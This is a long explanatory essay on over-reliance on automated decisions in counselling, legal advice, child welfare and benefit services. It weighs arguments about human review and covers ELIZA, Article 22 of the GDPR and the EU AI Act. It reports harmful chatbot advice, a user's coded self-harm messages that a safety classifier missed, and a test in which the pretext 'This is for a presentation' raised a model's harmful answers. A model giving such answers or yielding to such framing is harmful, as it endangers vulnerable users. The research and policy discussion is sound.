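# Over-reliance on automated decisions in counselling, legal help and other social services

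## What is being automated, and what over-reliance means

Counselling services, legal advice charities, care assessors and benefit offices now use software for work that trained staff used to do: listening to people's troubles, explaining what the law allows, and working out how much help someone needs or whether they qualify for money. Members of the public also use chatbots for the same things without going through a service. Over-reliance means following or depending on such a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies.

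The following cases are invented but ordinary. Late one night, a woman who has waited four months for a therapist tells a chatbot that she no longer sees the point of going on. It sends a kindly worded and mostly sensible reply within seconds, and no counsellor reads either message.

A tenant with an eviction notice asks a chatbot how long he has to reply to the court. The chatbot gives him a date that is a week too late, and he doesn't know a lawyer who could correct it.

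A nurse enters a disabled man's answers into a form, and a program uses them to set his home help at 24 hours a week, eight fewer than last year. She thinks the result is wrong for him, but the program doesn't let her change it.

### Rules, scores and language models

The nurse's program applies fixed rules. It adds a set number of points if the man cannot wash without help, and grants a set number of hours if his total passes a threshold. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of UK evidence written for the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, describes such systems as explicit "if-then" logic that does not learn from data. In principle a reader can trace how the answers led to the hours, but in practice the system may still be opaque, meaning that the people affected, or the people in charge, cannot find out how it reached a result. Fixed rules mostly go wrong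 when their designers misread the law or did not foresee a certain kind of case, and then everyone in that position gets the same wrong result.

A risk score is a number computed from records that estimates how likely an outcome is, such as harm to a child. Many scores come from machine learning models, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. The score describes a group. If 20 in every 100 families with similar records go on to harm a child, the score can be sound even when the family in front of the caseworker is one of the other 80. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, point out that agencies often collect their administrative data badly, and that predicting one person's behaviour from aggregate data is hard to do fairly.

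The woman and the tenant were both writing to a language model, the kind of system that current chatbots are built on. Language models are trained on large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary language. Most of their appeal is that they can handle questions no rule-writer thought of, but they also produce fluent statements that are false or invented. Sargeant treats this as a structural feature of the technology. Further training on legal material and making the model draw on a chosen set of documents both reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. The remaining questions are how much error a given service can tolerate and how likely its users are to catch it.

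Language models are the most common technology in the newer tools. Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or next to the UK justice system, 27 of them live, and found language models in 28, machine learning in 4 and a rules-based algorithm in 1. Sargeant deliberately left simple rule-based automation out of the review, so the last figure doesn't show how common fixed rules are in public services generally.

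### How much the software decides

Any of these systems can advise a worker, as when a caseworker sees a score, reads the file, talks to the family and then decides. With more automation, the system produces the decision, and a person reviews it and can change it before it takes effect. With full automation, the system gives the service or makes the decision with no person involved before it takes effect.

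The boundary between advice and review depends a good deal on working conditions. A caseworker with an hour for each file can treat a score as one piece of evidence among several, but with five minutes, the same caseworker is just approving a result, whatever the procedure manual calls it. Review also requires that the worker be able to override the system, replacing its result with another. The nurse is present and enters the data, but she can't override the result, so for practical purposes the program acts alone.

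Of the tools Sargeant mapped, 29 were for staff and 16 for the public. The public tools mostly gave information, sorted enquiries or helped with documents, and did not make final legal decisions. A chatbot that answers a tenant directly still acts alone on this scale, even though it may seem only to advise, because nobody checks for errors, such as a wrong date, before the tenant sees the answer. Some services reduce this risk with escalation, which passes a case from the system to a person when set signs appear, such as a mention of suicide. Escalation only helps if the system detects the sign and someone is on duty to take the case.

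### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means ignoring a system's output when following it would have given a better result. Researchers usually measure both by having people answer a question, showing them the system's answer, and letting them change their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter. When a person's first answer is right and the system's is wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. When the first answer is wrong and the system's is right, switching is correct reliance on the system and keeping the first answer is under-reliance.

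To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a care assessor handles 100 cases and forms a first view of each before seeing the tool's recommendation.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's first view right | 75 | 6 |
| Assessor's first view wrong | 15 | 4 |

If she ignores the tool she gets 81 cases right (75 + 6) and under-relies in 15. If she always follows it she gets 90 right (75 + 15), which is better, but she has over-relied in the 6 cases where her own judgment was sound. An assessor who could tell good advice from bad would get 96. The remaining 4 are beyond both of them. (On a broader definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice, always following the tool means 10 cases of over-reliance and not 6. Published rates differ partly for this reason.)

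So always obeying an accurate tool can raise the average and still be over-reliance. Discussing the research literature in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that people who go along with a highly accurate system may perform well, but they are complying with it, and their good results do not show that they could spot its mistakes. Whether that matters depends on what happens in the 6 cases. If a disabled man loses home help that the assessor knew he needed, a better average does little to justify his loss, though it reflects a real benefit to the 15 people whom the tool protected from her errors.

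Reliance is a behaviour, so it also differs from trust, which is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time, cut their workload or avoid risk. A caseworker can think poorly of a score and follow it anyway, because disagreeing means filling in an extra form and taking the blame if something goes wrong. Surveys of how much staff trust a tool will not detect this kind of reliance.

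Under-reliance can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on a question-answering game in which human teams could consult two AI systems. On average, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help (under-reliance) and let the AI mislead them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first (over-reliance). But over-reliance rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one system gave the same wrong answer as the team, because the team took the agreement as confirmation.

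It is uncertain how far such results carry over to social services. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour and found 22, of which 20 used novices. People answering quiz questions don't have a caseworker's training or a queue of cases to get through.

### Clients, workers and agencies

The tenant, as the client, over-relies by accepting the date and acting on it. The answer's wording strongly influences this. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Multiplying reliance by each model's rate of overconfidence gave the predicted chance that someone would rely on a wrong answer, which was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are out of date, because both models date from 2024 and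 newer ones make fewer errors. Confident wording probably still leads people to rely on wrong answers, since a reader who cannot check the content can judge it only by its tone.

A worker over-relies on a score by following it when evidence in the file contradicts it, or by not opening the file. Psychologists distinguish automation complacency, which is checking a system's output too little because it is usually right, from automation bias, which is using the output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Training does not remove the risk. According to Sargeant, 64 UK court cases involving poor use of language models, including invented legal references, had been recorded by May 2026. People without a lawyer accounted for 37 of them, and others for the remaining 27.

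An agency over-relies on automation when it removes the staff who could have caught the errors, or keeps them but gives them no power to act. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997 about automation in general, called this "automation abuse". Designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects human performance, and the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse promotes both "misuse" (over-reliance) and "disuse" (under-reliance) by the people operating the machine.

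An agency can over-rely on a program even when no individual does. The nurse already doubts the 24-hour figure. Training her to be more sceptical would achieve nothing, because managers above her made the decision to depend on the program. Much of the advice on over-reliance concerns what users think, so it does not apply to cases like hers.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern in which someone comes to substitute the system for their own thinking or for other people. Counting a counselling chatbot's right and wrong answers would not detect overdependence. Someone who talks to the chatbot every night may get reasonable advice each time and still be worse off after a year if the habit has displaced their friends.

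### Discretion on the front line

The work that these systems take over has always required judgment as well as applying rules. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, legal services staff and others who deal with the public directly. These workers have discretion to decide, within limits set from above, the nature, amount and quality of the benefits and penalties that people receive. Lipsky argued that their individual decisions, added together, are in effect the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended.

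More rules do not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that workers could only enforce them selectively, and choosing which rules to enforce is a form of discretion. Lipsky gave several reasons why discretion persists. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. Others call for a response to the person, because the public wants compassion and flexibility from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that the worker can do something for them, which helps keep the arrangement legitimate. This last reason is a weaker argument for keeping people in the job, because it explains why staff and clients value discretion but does not show that discretion improves decisions.

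Lipsky did not think society was ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". But his book also describes how caseworkers with too many clients and too little money process people in bulk and, at worst, fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Discretion allows emotional bias, where a provider's feelings change an outcome for reasons irrelevant to the case, and noise, where similar cases are decided differently depending on who is on duty. Reformers therefore keep switching between limiting discretion and expanding it. Lipsky described health planners who were writing a fixed format for ambulance dispatchers while others were replacing untrained admission clerks with health professionals for greater sensitivity. Some tasks, such as processing a permit application, involve little discretion to begin with, so automating them sacrifices much less.

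Saxena and colleagues spent eight months in a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States that served about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings and interviewed staff about four algorithms in daily use. They concluded that relying too heavily on algorithms to serve the bureaucracy's own processes can damage workers' discretion, but that algorithms can help with discretionary work if the agency's processes fully support them. Because the evidence comes from observation and interviews at one agency, it shows how such damage can happen but not how often it does.

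The same study raises a difficulty for defining over-reliance as following a tool more than its accuracy warrants. Applying that definition requires knowing how accurate the tool is, and in child welfare the outcomes are poorly and inconsistently defined. A family's circumstances can stabilise and worsen several times, so it is unclear when to check whether a decision was right. Sargeant reports a similar problem with legal data, which rarely contain a settled correct answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues report one with advice about life choices. Some errors are clear, such as a wrong court deadline. For many other decisions, the best available standard is what a careful and well-informed worker would have done, even though careful workers disagree.

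### Why a wrong answer costs more here

Someone who gets a poor film recommendation soon notices and picks another film. A bad answer is harder to spot for the woman writing at night, who is too distressed to question it, and for the tenant, who asked because he does not know the law. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, calls it particularly dangerous when the user lacks the expertise to scrutinise an answer and the model can give a plausible justification for a wrong one. Many people know they are in this position, and in an earlier poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. Disclaimers are the usual remedy, but users can stop noticing them over time.

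Clients also seldom have an alternative. Lipsky observed that people can rarely choose their public services, and that the poor must take whatever their community arranges for health care, welfare and housing. A client who complains risks antagonising the worker who decides the case. Clients don't run that risk with a chatbot, but many people use one because they cannot get or afford anything else.

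KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. Sixteen percent had used AI tools for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. It was 30% among people without health insurance and 14% among the insured, but the uninsured are also younger, so insurance alone may not explain the gap. Nine percent of all adults had talked through personal concerns with an AI tool as they might with a companion.

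Among everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health questions, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason. Nineteen percent said they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. For most users, then, convenience matters more than lack of access, but a large minority have nowhere else to go, and a system's mistakes are likely to harm them most. Of those who had asked about mental health, 42% later followed up with a mental health professional. That figure is based on 234 respondents, with a margin of error of 8 points, and does not show how many of the others needed to follow up. By June 2026, KFF found that 29% of adults were using AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before.

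Finally, some of the harm is permanent. A tenant who misses a court deadline can lose his home, and a successful appeal a year later does not give a disabled man back the months he spent without enough help. There is almost no evidence on how often this happens, at least for legal help in Britain. Sargeant found no study of how people were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their case in a UK justice setting. The existing evaluations mostly record whether staff say the tool saved them time.

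## The case for requiring a person and the case for letting machines act alone

Some people argue that because some of these errors are permanent, a person should take part in every such decision or conversation before it affects the client. Others reply that there are too few people to do this, so the rule would leave many clients with no help. Both sides accept that people and machines make mistakes, but they disagree about which mistakes are worse and whether a service owes its clients contact with a person as well as a correct answer.

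A hypothetical example helps to compare the two arguments. A man wakes at 3 a.m. in distress. His doctor has referred him for counselling, but the waiting list is six months long, and he isn't sure he is ill enough to ring anyone. A chatbot on his phone will answer at once, and nobody will read the conversation.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, the best-known opponent of machine therapy, also wrote the first famous chatbot. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) described the program in enough detail that readers would stop finding it mysterious. ELIZA scanned a typed sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranking one and applied a template attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched only "you" and "me", kept the word between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you". Once it had found a keyword, it discarded everything after the next comma or full stop. If it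 found none, it printed a remark with no content or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

The main script imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects clients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient and maintains their "sense of being heard and understood".

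People confided in ELIZA anyway. eMHIC, a digital mental health network, retells the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with the program. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its influence, quotes the passage and his conclusion that computers should not make judicial decisions or psychiatric judgments. He wrote that they might sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

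Weizenbaum's argument was about what is fitting for a machine to do. Later critics have added practical reasons, and together they make a case with four premises:

- Designers cannot foresee every situation.
- A person can notice things that nobody thought to ask about.
- Being heard by someone who can answer for the decision is part of the service.
- When a decision goes wrong, clients and courts need a person whom they can hold responsible.

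### Cases that nobody foresaw

Saxena and colleagues studied a child-welfare agency where one algorithm assessed a child's behaviour, risks and needs over the last 30 days. If a boy's father died six weeks ago, a caseworker can take that into account, but the death falls outside the 30-day window. In 14 of the 20 interviews and 30 of the 40 meetings held to plan a lasting home for a child, staff complained that an algorithm missed important context.

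The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that statistical rules generally predict at least as well as clinicians, accepted that there are exceptions. His example was a formula that correctly predicts, most weeks, that a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. Suppose 4 families in 100 are real exceptions and the score is right about the rest. A worker who overrides the score for those 4 and for 10 other families corrects 4 errors but introduces 10 new ones.

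Supporters of human judgment can answer that some cases matter more than others. If the 4 include a child in danger, and the 10 each led only to a wasted visit, the worker has done well. But a wasted visit can be serious too. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on workshops with American parents and child-welfare workers, in which one parent described investigators stripping her child naked and searching the whole house. Cases do differ in importance, but that justifies requiring a person only if the person can pick out real exceptions reasonably well.

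### What a person can notice

A person may also have information that the system lacks. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that these workers have information from the call, while the county's risk score condenses hundreds of items from administrative records. The score draws on more history than a worker could read during a call, but the worker can hear how the caller sounds and ask another question.

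In *Human vs Machine*, an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Thea Snow imagines a London social worker called Molly in a similar job. A child has missed a week of school, and the tool rates the risk as low. Molly rings the mother, who sounds wildly erratic. Very few of the thousands of parents Molly has dealt with have seemed so unstable, so she suspects acute psychosis and escalates the case. A statistical tool would probably miss something so rare.

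Snow also imagines a case in which a neighbour reports shouting and crying, and the tool again rates the risk as low. Molly orders a visit because a colleague told her that morning about a child who died after staff dismissed a similar report. This is emotional bias, though to Molly it may feel like insight. She is also in a hurry. Social workers in several London boroughs told Snow that they were expected to process 10 to 15 cases a day. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), which surveys the tools used in American child welfare, reports that workers there generally have no training in statistical thinking and rely on experience, intuition and their own rules of thumb.

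The premise is strongest where the worker hears a voice or visits a home. It is weaker for written conversations, because a current language model, unlike ELIZA, processes everything the client types, including remarks that no designer anticipated. A counsellor reading the man's messages at 3 a.m. would see the same words as the chatbot, but she could ring him, and her suspicions might be more accurate. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close she was to it. Messages written only in the code did not trigger the separate safety classifier. A counsellor who had learned the code would have understood them, but one who came on duty that night might well not have. The chatbot's own replies are a second safeguard, and they offered crisis contacts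 in nearly all the risky conversations that the classifier missed.

### Being heard

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lose by it. He believed computer therapy would spread an image of human beings that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". In particular, he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects.

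Weizenbaum offered no evidence that patients react this way, and his own comparison with surgeons partly weakens his argument. He wrote that many surgeons come to see their patients, and eventually themselves, as things to cut and sew. If so, a human provider will not necessarily treat the client as a whole person. Supporters of computer therapy made a similar point about the overcrowded state hospitals of the time, which they considered more dehumanising than a computer. Weizenbaum answered that a surgeon needs some distance to operate but should still keep the whole person in mind. In his view, a program is incapable of even attempting this, though surgeons may also fail at it.

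The premise is more persuasive without the prediction about patients' self-image. ELIZA's users felt heard although no one had heard them, and today's chatbots are far better at producing that feeling. But a client may want another person to know about her situation and be answerable for what happens next, which better software can't provide. When a woman tells an official that she can't live on her benefit award, the official has to decide whether to act. Some clients care a great deal about this, while others, perhaps including the man at 3 a.m., might prefer that nobody knew.

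### Someone to hold responsible

Weizenbaum had made a different argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which described large military and government systems that teams of programmers had patched together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left and nobody understood all of it. He argued that nobody is then responsible for what the system does, and people lose any basis for challenging "what the machine says". When Weizenbaum was young, his father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could still read the text, imagine its author and disagree with him. People can't do the same with a patched-together system, because it has no author in that sense.

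One objection to requiring a person is that an organisation can be responsible for its software without involving a worker in every decision. A parent in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops said that "people make decisions and program the computers to carry out those decisions". Courts can take the same approach. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a case about food benefits in Missouri, a federal judge held the state's social services department responsible for a phone system so congested that applicants could not complete a required interview, although no individual had decided to exclude them.

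Putting a named worker in the process can also give an agency someone to blame. Workers in the workshops worried that if they disagreed with a risk score and a child later died, the score would be used as evidence against them. Some writers call a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

Defenders of the premise can reply that a lawsuit against a state takes far longer than most clients can wait. The tenant with a wrong court date needs someone who can correct it this week. This is a good reason to want a worker with the time and power to override the system, but not a reason for a rule that only puts an official's name at the bottom of the letter.

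### What families, workers and professional bodies want

Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom child welfare agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system, and asked whether agencies should use predictive risk scores at all. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current scores would lead to better outcomes, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. The researchers argue against the scores, and they recruited partly through a parents' organisation and partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, so the figures do not represent parents or workers in general. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites other research in which families and workers thought that certain proposed tools would bring considerable benefit.

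Participants distrusted the people too. Twenty-six did not trust child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. Two doctoral students, an attorney, an agency administrator and a therapist spoke against fully automating decisions. One of the students did not want to hand the whole decision to a tool, but wondered whether letting a caseworker override it was "just sort of a form of bias in itself". Several parents opposed using scores to decide whether to remove a child. Parents and workers mostly asked instead for money paid directly to families, smaller caseloads, and better training and pay for staff. This testimony supports requiring a person less strongly than it first appears, because many of these parents had suffered from decisions that people made.

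Professional opposition has been more direct in mental health. According to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, a group of social workers brought state legislator Bob Morgan accounts of chatbots giving dangerous advice. In one, from a therapist, a chatbot told a person with an addiction to take more drugs. Morgan drafted a bill, and in 2025 Illinois barred therapists from using AI except for administrative tasks and barred chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness. Such accounts show that harm is possible, but not how common it is.

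Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that bans like this one miss a large part of the problem, since many people turn to general chatbots and companion apps whose fine print says they are not therapy. She objected that these products keep users engaged by telling them what they want to hear. But she foresaw a place in counselling for chatbots that researchers have tested rigorously and that humans monitor.

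### The comparison with no help

Advocates of letting machines act alone point first to the people who never reach a human provider. They say it is unfair to compare a chatbot with a good therapist, or benefits software with a careful official, when the real alternative is often a long queue, a tired and prejudiced worker or nothing at all. John Greist, a psychiatrist who developed computer programs for treating anxiety and depression, told Psychiatric Times that his behaviour therapy program achieved substantially less than the very best therapists did, but that fewer than 10% of people could get to those therapists.

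Stamatis and colleagues collect recent figures for the same argument:

- Worldwide, 6.9% of people with mental health disorders receive effective treatment.
- In the United States, fewer than 20% of psychiatrists have room for new patients.
- The median wait for American psychiatric services is between 43 and 67 days.
- About 137 million Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals, and filling the gap would take an estimated 6,800 practitioners.

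The lead authors work for the company that makes Ash, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they took these figures from other studies, and few people on either side deny that there is a shortage. The figures do not show how many of the people waiting would benefit from a chatbot.

Missouri's food-benefit phone lines are a well-documented case of people failing to reach anyone. Federal rules require an interview before a household can receive the benefit. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) reconstructed what happened from court documents. Nearly half of the state's denials were procedural, meaning the applicant had missed a step such as the interview rather than been found ineligible. Callers abandoned 32% of calls that reached the interview queue. Some of the people who sued had rung ten or twenty times.

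The shortage made itself worse. Applicants for food benefits have nowhere else to go, so those who hang up ring again and lengthen the queue. As a rough illustration, if 32% of callers hung up at each attempt and all of them rang back, 100 applicants would make about 147 calls. The standard staffing formula for call centres assumes that callers who hang up do not ring back, so an agency that followed it would hire too few people.

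Critics of automation make the strong objection that this comparison takes the staff shortage for granted. A legislature can pay for more counsellors and phone staff, though it may feel less pressure to do so once a chatbot is answering the public. It can also run the existing service better. Daw and colleagues' model suggests that Missouri could get the same improvement from fewer new staff if it also shortened each call and made households renew their benefits less often. They also report that in Los Angeles, letting applicants ring for an interview when they chose raised approvals by 6%. Missouri applicants could already do this in theory, but there were too few staff to answer.

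Advocates of letting machines act alone reply that hiring takes time. Missouri's department had trouble keeping the staff it had, and new workers need long training, so plans to hire don't help someone who needs help at 3 a.m. tonight. That is true in the short term, but it is a poor defence of an arrangement that is still in place ten years later. The particular system also has to be better than no help at all, because bad advice can leave someone worse off than no advice.

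### Consistency and disclosure

Software works at any hour and doesn't get tired. Its defenders also say it treats like cases alike, because a fixed formula gives the same result for the same facts, whichever official uses it. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, has argued that this consistency is one of the main advantages of algorithms over human judgment.

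An automated system is just as consistent in its mistakes, whereas a careless official harms only some of her own clients. But an agency can correct a rule once for everybody. Daw and colleagues describe an earlier case, *Barry v. Lyon*, in which an automated check had imposed an extra condition on food benefits that federal law did not allow. Somebody had to notice the error and take the state to court, but the remedy was then just to remove the check. Correcting the habits of several hundred officials would have been much harder.

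Sunstein's argument applies to fixed rules and to most risk scores, but much less to language models. Stamatis and colleagues repeatedly asked several models the same 30 questions about suicide. On one of the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, GPT-5.1 answered directly in 81% of its responses and held back in the rest. In another test, adding the words "This is for a presentation" raised the same model's share of harmful answers about eating disorders from 58% to 83%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and may be steadier. Still, language models can introduce a new kind of noise, because two people with the same trouble may word it differently and get different answers.

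Another premise is that some people tell a machine things they would not tell a person. Weizenbaum's secretary is the classic example, though a single anecdote about a 1960s novelty is very weak evidence. The child-welfare workshops suggest a stronger reason. A worker at a private agency said that "people can't ask for help without a report", and a parent said that communities hide their struggles for this reason. A mother who fears that a counsellor will report her might well be more open with a chatbot.

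More disclosure counts in favour of a machine only if it leads to better help or if telling the machine is itself a relief. A client may be wrong to believe that a chatbot understands her or that the conversation is private. If a mother discloses that her partner is violent, a person could help her to leave safely. The reporting duty that makes her afraid to tell a person also exists to protect her children.

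### The limit on numbers

The last premise concerns capacity. If the law requires a person in every case, the number of people a service can help depends on how many staff it can hire. In 1966, the year of Weizenbaum's paper, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested in *A computer method of psychotherapy* that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour", with human therapists helping to design and operate it.

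Missouri's interview rule supports this argument. The department had between 200 and 300 staff for all its phone work, but estimated that it needed more than 400 on interviews alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. An interview can help applicants because staff can explain complicated rules, but for those who never got through, the requirement was only an obstacle. Many of them might have eaten better that month if a program had been able to check their documents and approve the straightforward cases. The state could also have dropped the interview for those cases without automating anything.

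Reaching more people is worthwhile only if the help is good, and a system that serves several hundred people an hour also repeats its mistakes at that rate. How much a rule requiring a person limits capacity also depends on which cases it covers. Suppose a counsellor can deal with 20 conversations in a night. If she must take part in every conversation, the service can help 20 people. If she takes only the 1 in 20 that show signs of danger, it can help 400. But the machine then handles the other 380 conversations alone, so the service no longer requires a person in every case and relies on the system to pick out the right 20.

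### The man at 3 a.m.

A strict requirement for a person rules out the chatbot and leaves him with a phone line or nothing. Advocates of automation compare the chatbot with no help, which is often too bleak a comparison. In the United States, trained people answer the 988 crisis line all night, and he should talk to one of them if he is thinking of killing himself. But many people would never ring, because they are ashamed or think their trouble is too small. If he is one of them, his choice is between the chatbot and no help, as the advocates say.

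The requirement may also not cover the chatbot he ends up using. A law like the one in Illinois stops his clinic from offering a therapy chatbot, but he can still use a general one that disclaims any therapeutic purpose. Stamatis and colleagues report that general models produced harmful content more often than Ash did in most of their tests. Even if one discounts this finding because of the company's interest in it, a ban on supervised products could push people towards unsupervised ones.

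The case for the machine also has difficulties. Suppose 1,000 people are in his position, and 20 of them would come to serious harm during the six months without help. If a chatbot would prevent 6 of those harms but cause 2 new ones, 16 people would come to harm instead of 20, and someone who cares only about the total would offer it. Someone who thinks a service is especially responsible for harm it causes would give more weight to the 2 new harms. And if the same money could pay for a night counsellor who would prevent 10 of the 20 harms, the chatbot would be the worse choice even on the total.

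These numbers are invented, and real ones would change many people's minds. A chatbot that prevented 15 harms and caused none would be hard to refuse on Weizenbaum's grounds alone, and one that caused more harm than it prevented would have few defenders. His claim that some tasks are unfit for a machine, even if it performs them well, is a moral one that no trial can settle. Much of the rest of the dispute turns on questions of fact:

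- On the same cases, do providers' feelings and prejudices do more damage than machine error?
- Do workers who see a system's output notice when it is wrong?
- What has happened to clients in services where staff could not change the result?
- Do people who talk to a chatbot while they wait end up better or worse than people who only wait, and how many come to serious harm?
- Does a tenant who asks a chatbot about the law do better than one who has no advice at all?
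- Do agencies that automate a service go on to employ fewer people in it?
- Can clients find out why a decision went against them and get a wrong one changed in time, and does having a person involved make this easier?

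## The case for human review, and its critics

Most legislatures let software propose a result in these decisions but require a person to decide whether it takes effect. In the nurse's case, the program would still propose 24 hours of home help a week for the disabled man, but she could change the figure to 32 if she knew something about him that the form left out. The appeal is that the agency would get the consistency of a formula while the man would still have someone able to make an exception.

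This only works if the reviewer meets several conditions:

- She has time to look at the case as well as the result.
- She has information about the client, including facts that the system did not use.
- She has the skill to tell a bad result from a good one.
- She has the authority to change the result and won't suffer for doing so.
- She actually uses all of these.

Reviewers' time is expensive. Suppose an agency makes 2,000 care assessments a month. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. Spending three minutes on each would take 100 hours, which is less than one full-time job. An agency that bought the software to save staff time will be tempted to choose the shorter review.

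The skill condition also gets harder to meet as the software improves. If a program gets 90 cases in 100 right and the reviewer catches half of its errors, she corrects 5 cases. She does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than 5 of the 90 correct results. If the program gets 98 right and she still catches half of the errors, she corrects 1 case, and a single mistaken override cancels it out. (This counts all errors as equal.)

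### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

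Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, official guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Read literally, such a restriction no longer applies once an agency has an employee approve each decision, even if the employee doesn't review it. European regulators have tried to close this loophole by insisting that the person's involvement be meaningful. The UK's Information Commissioner, for example, advised in 2020 that Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision that someone has merely rubber-stamped.

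In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A bank had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked the score out. SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Without the ruling, the applicant could have been left with no explanation from either company, because the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

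The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys a risk score from a contractor and refuses almost everyone who scores above a certain number. Legally, the contractor may then have made the decision, even though an official signs every letter. But the court did not define how much reliance is too much. A caseworker is probably making her own decisions if she reads each file and departs from the score in a quarter of cases, but probably not if she departs from it twice a year. The office has to record how often its staff disagree with the score to know which is happening.

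The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends a similar test as good practice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume the system is deciding by itself and to set up safeguards accordingly.

### The EU AI Act and the UK's reform

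Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

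These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. Benefit systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already have their own safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

Green reviewed the 2021 draft of the Act along with his other documents. He objected that none of these policies required anyone to test, before launch, whether people could oversee the system. Overseers may miss most of a system's errors even when it has a clear screen, a manual and a stop button.

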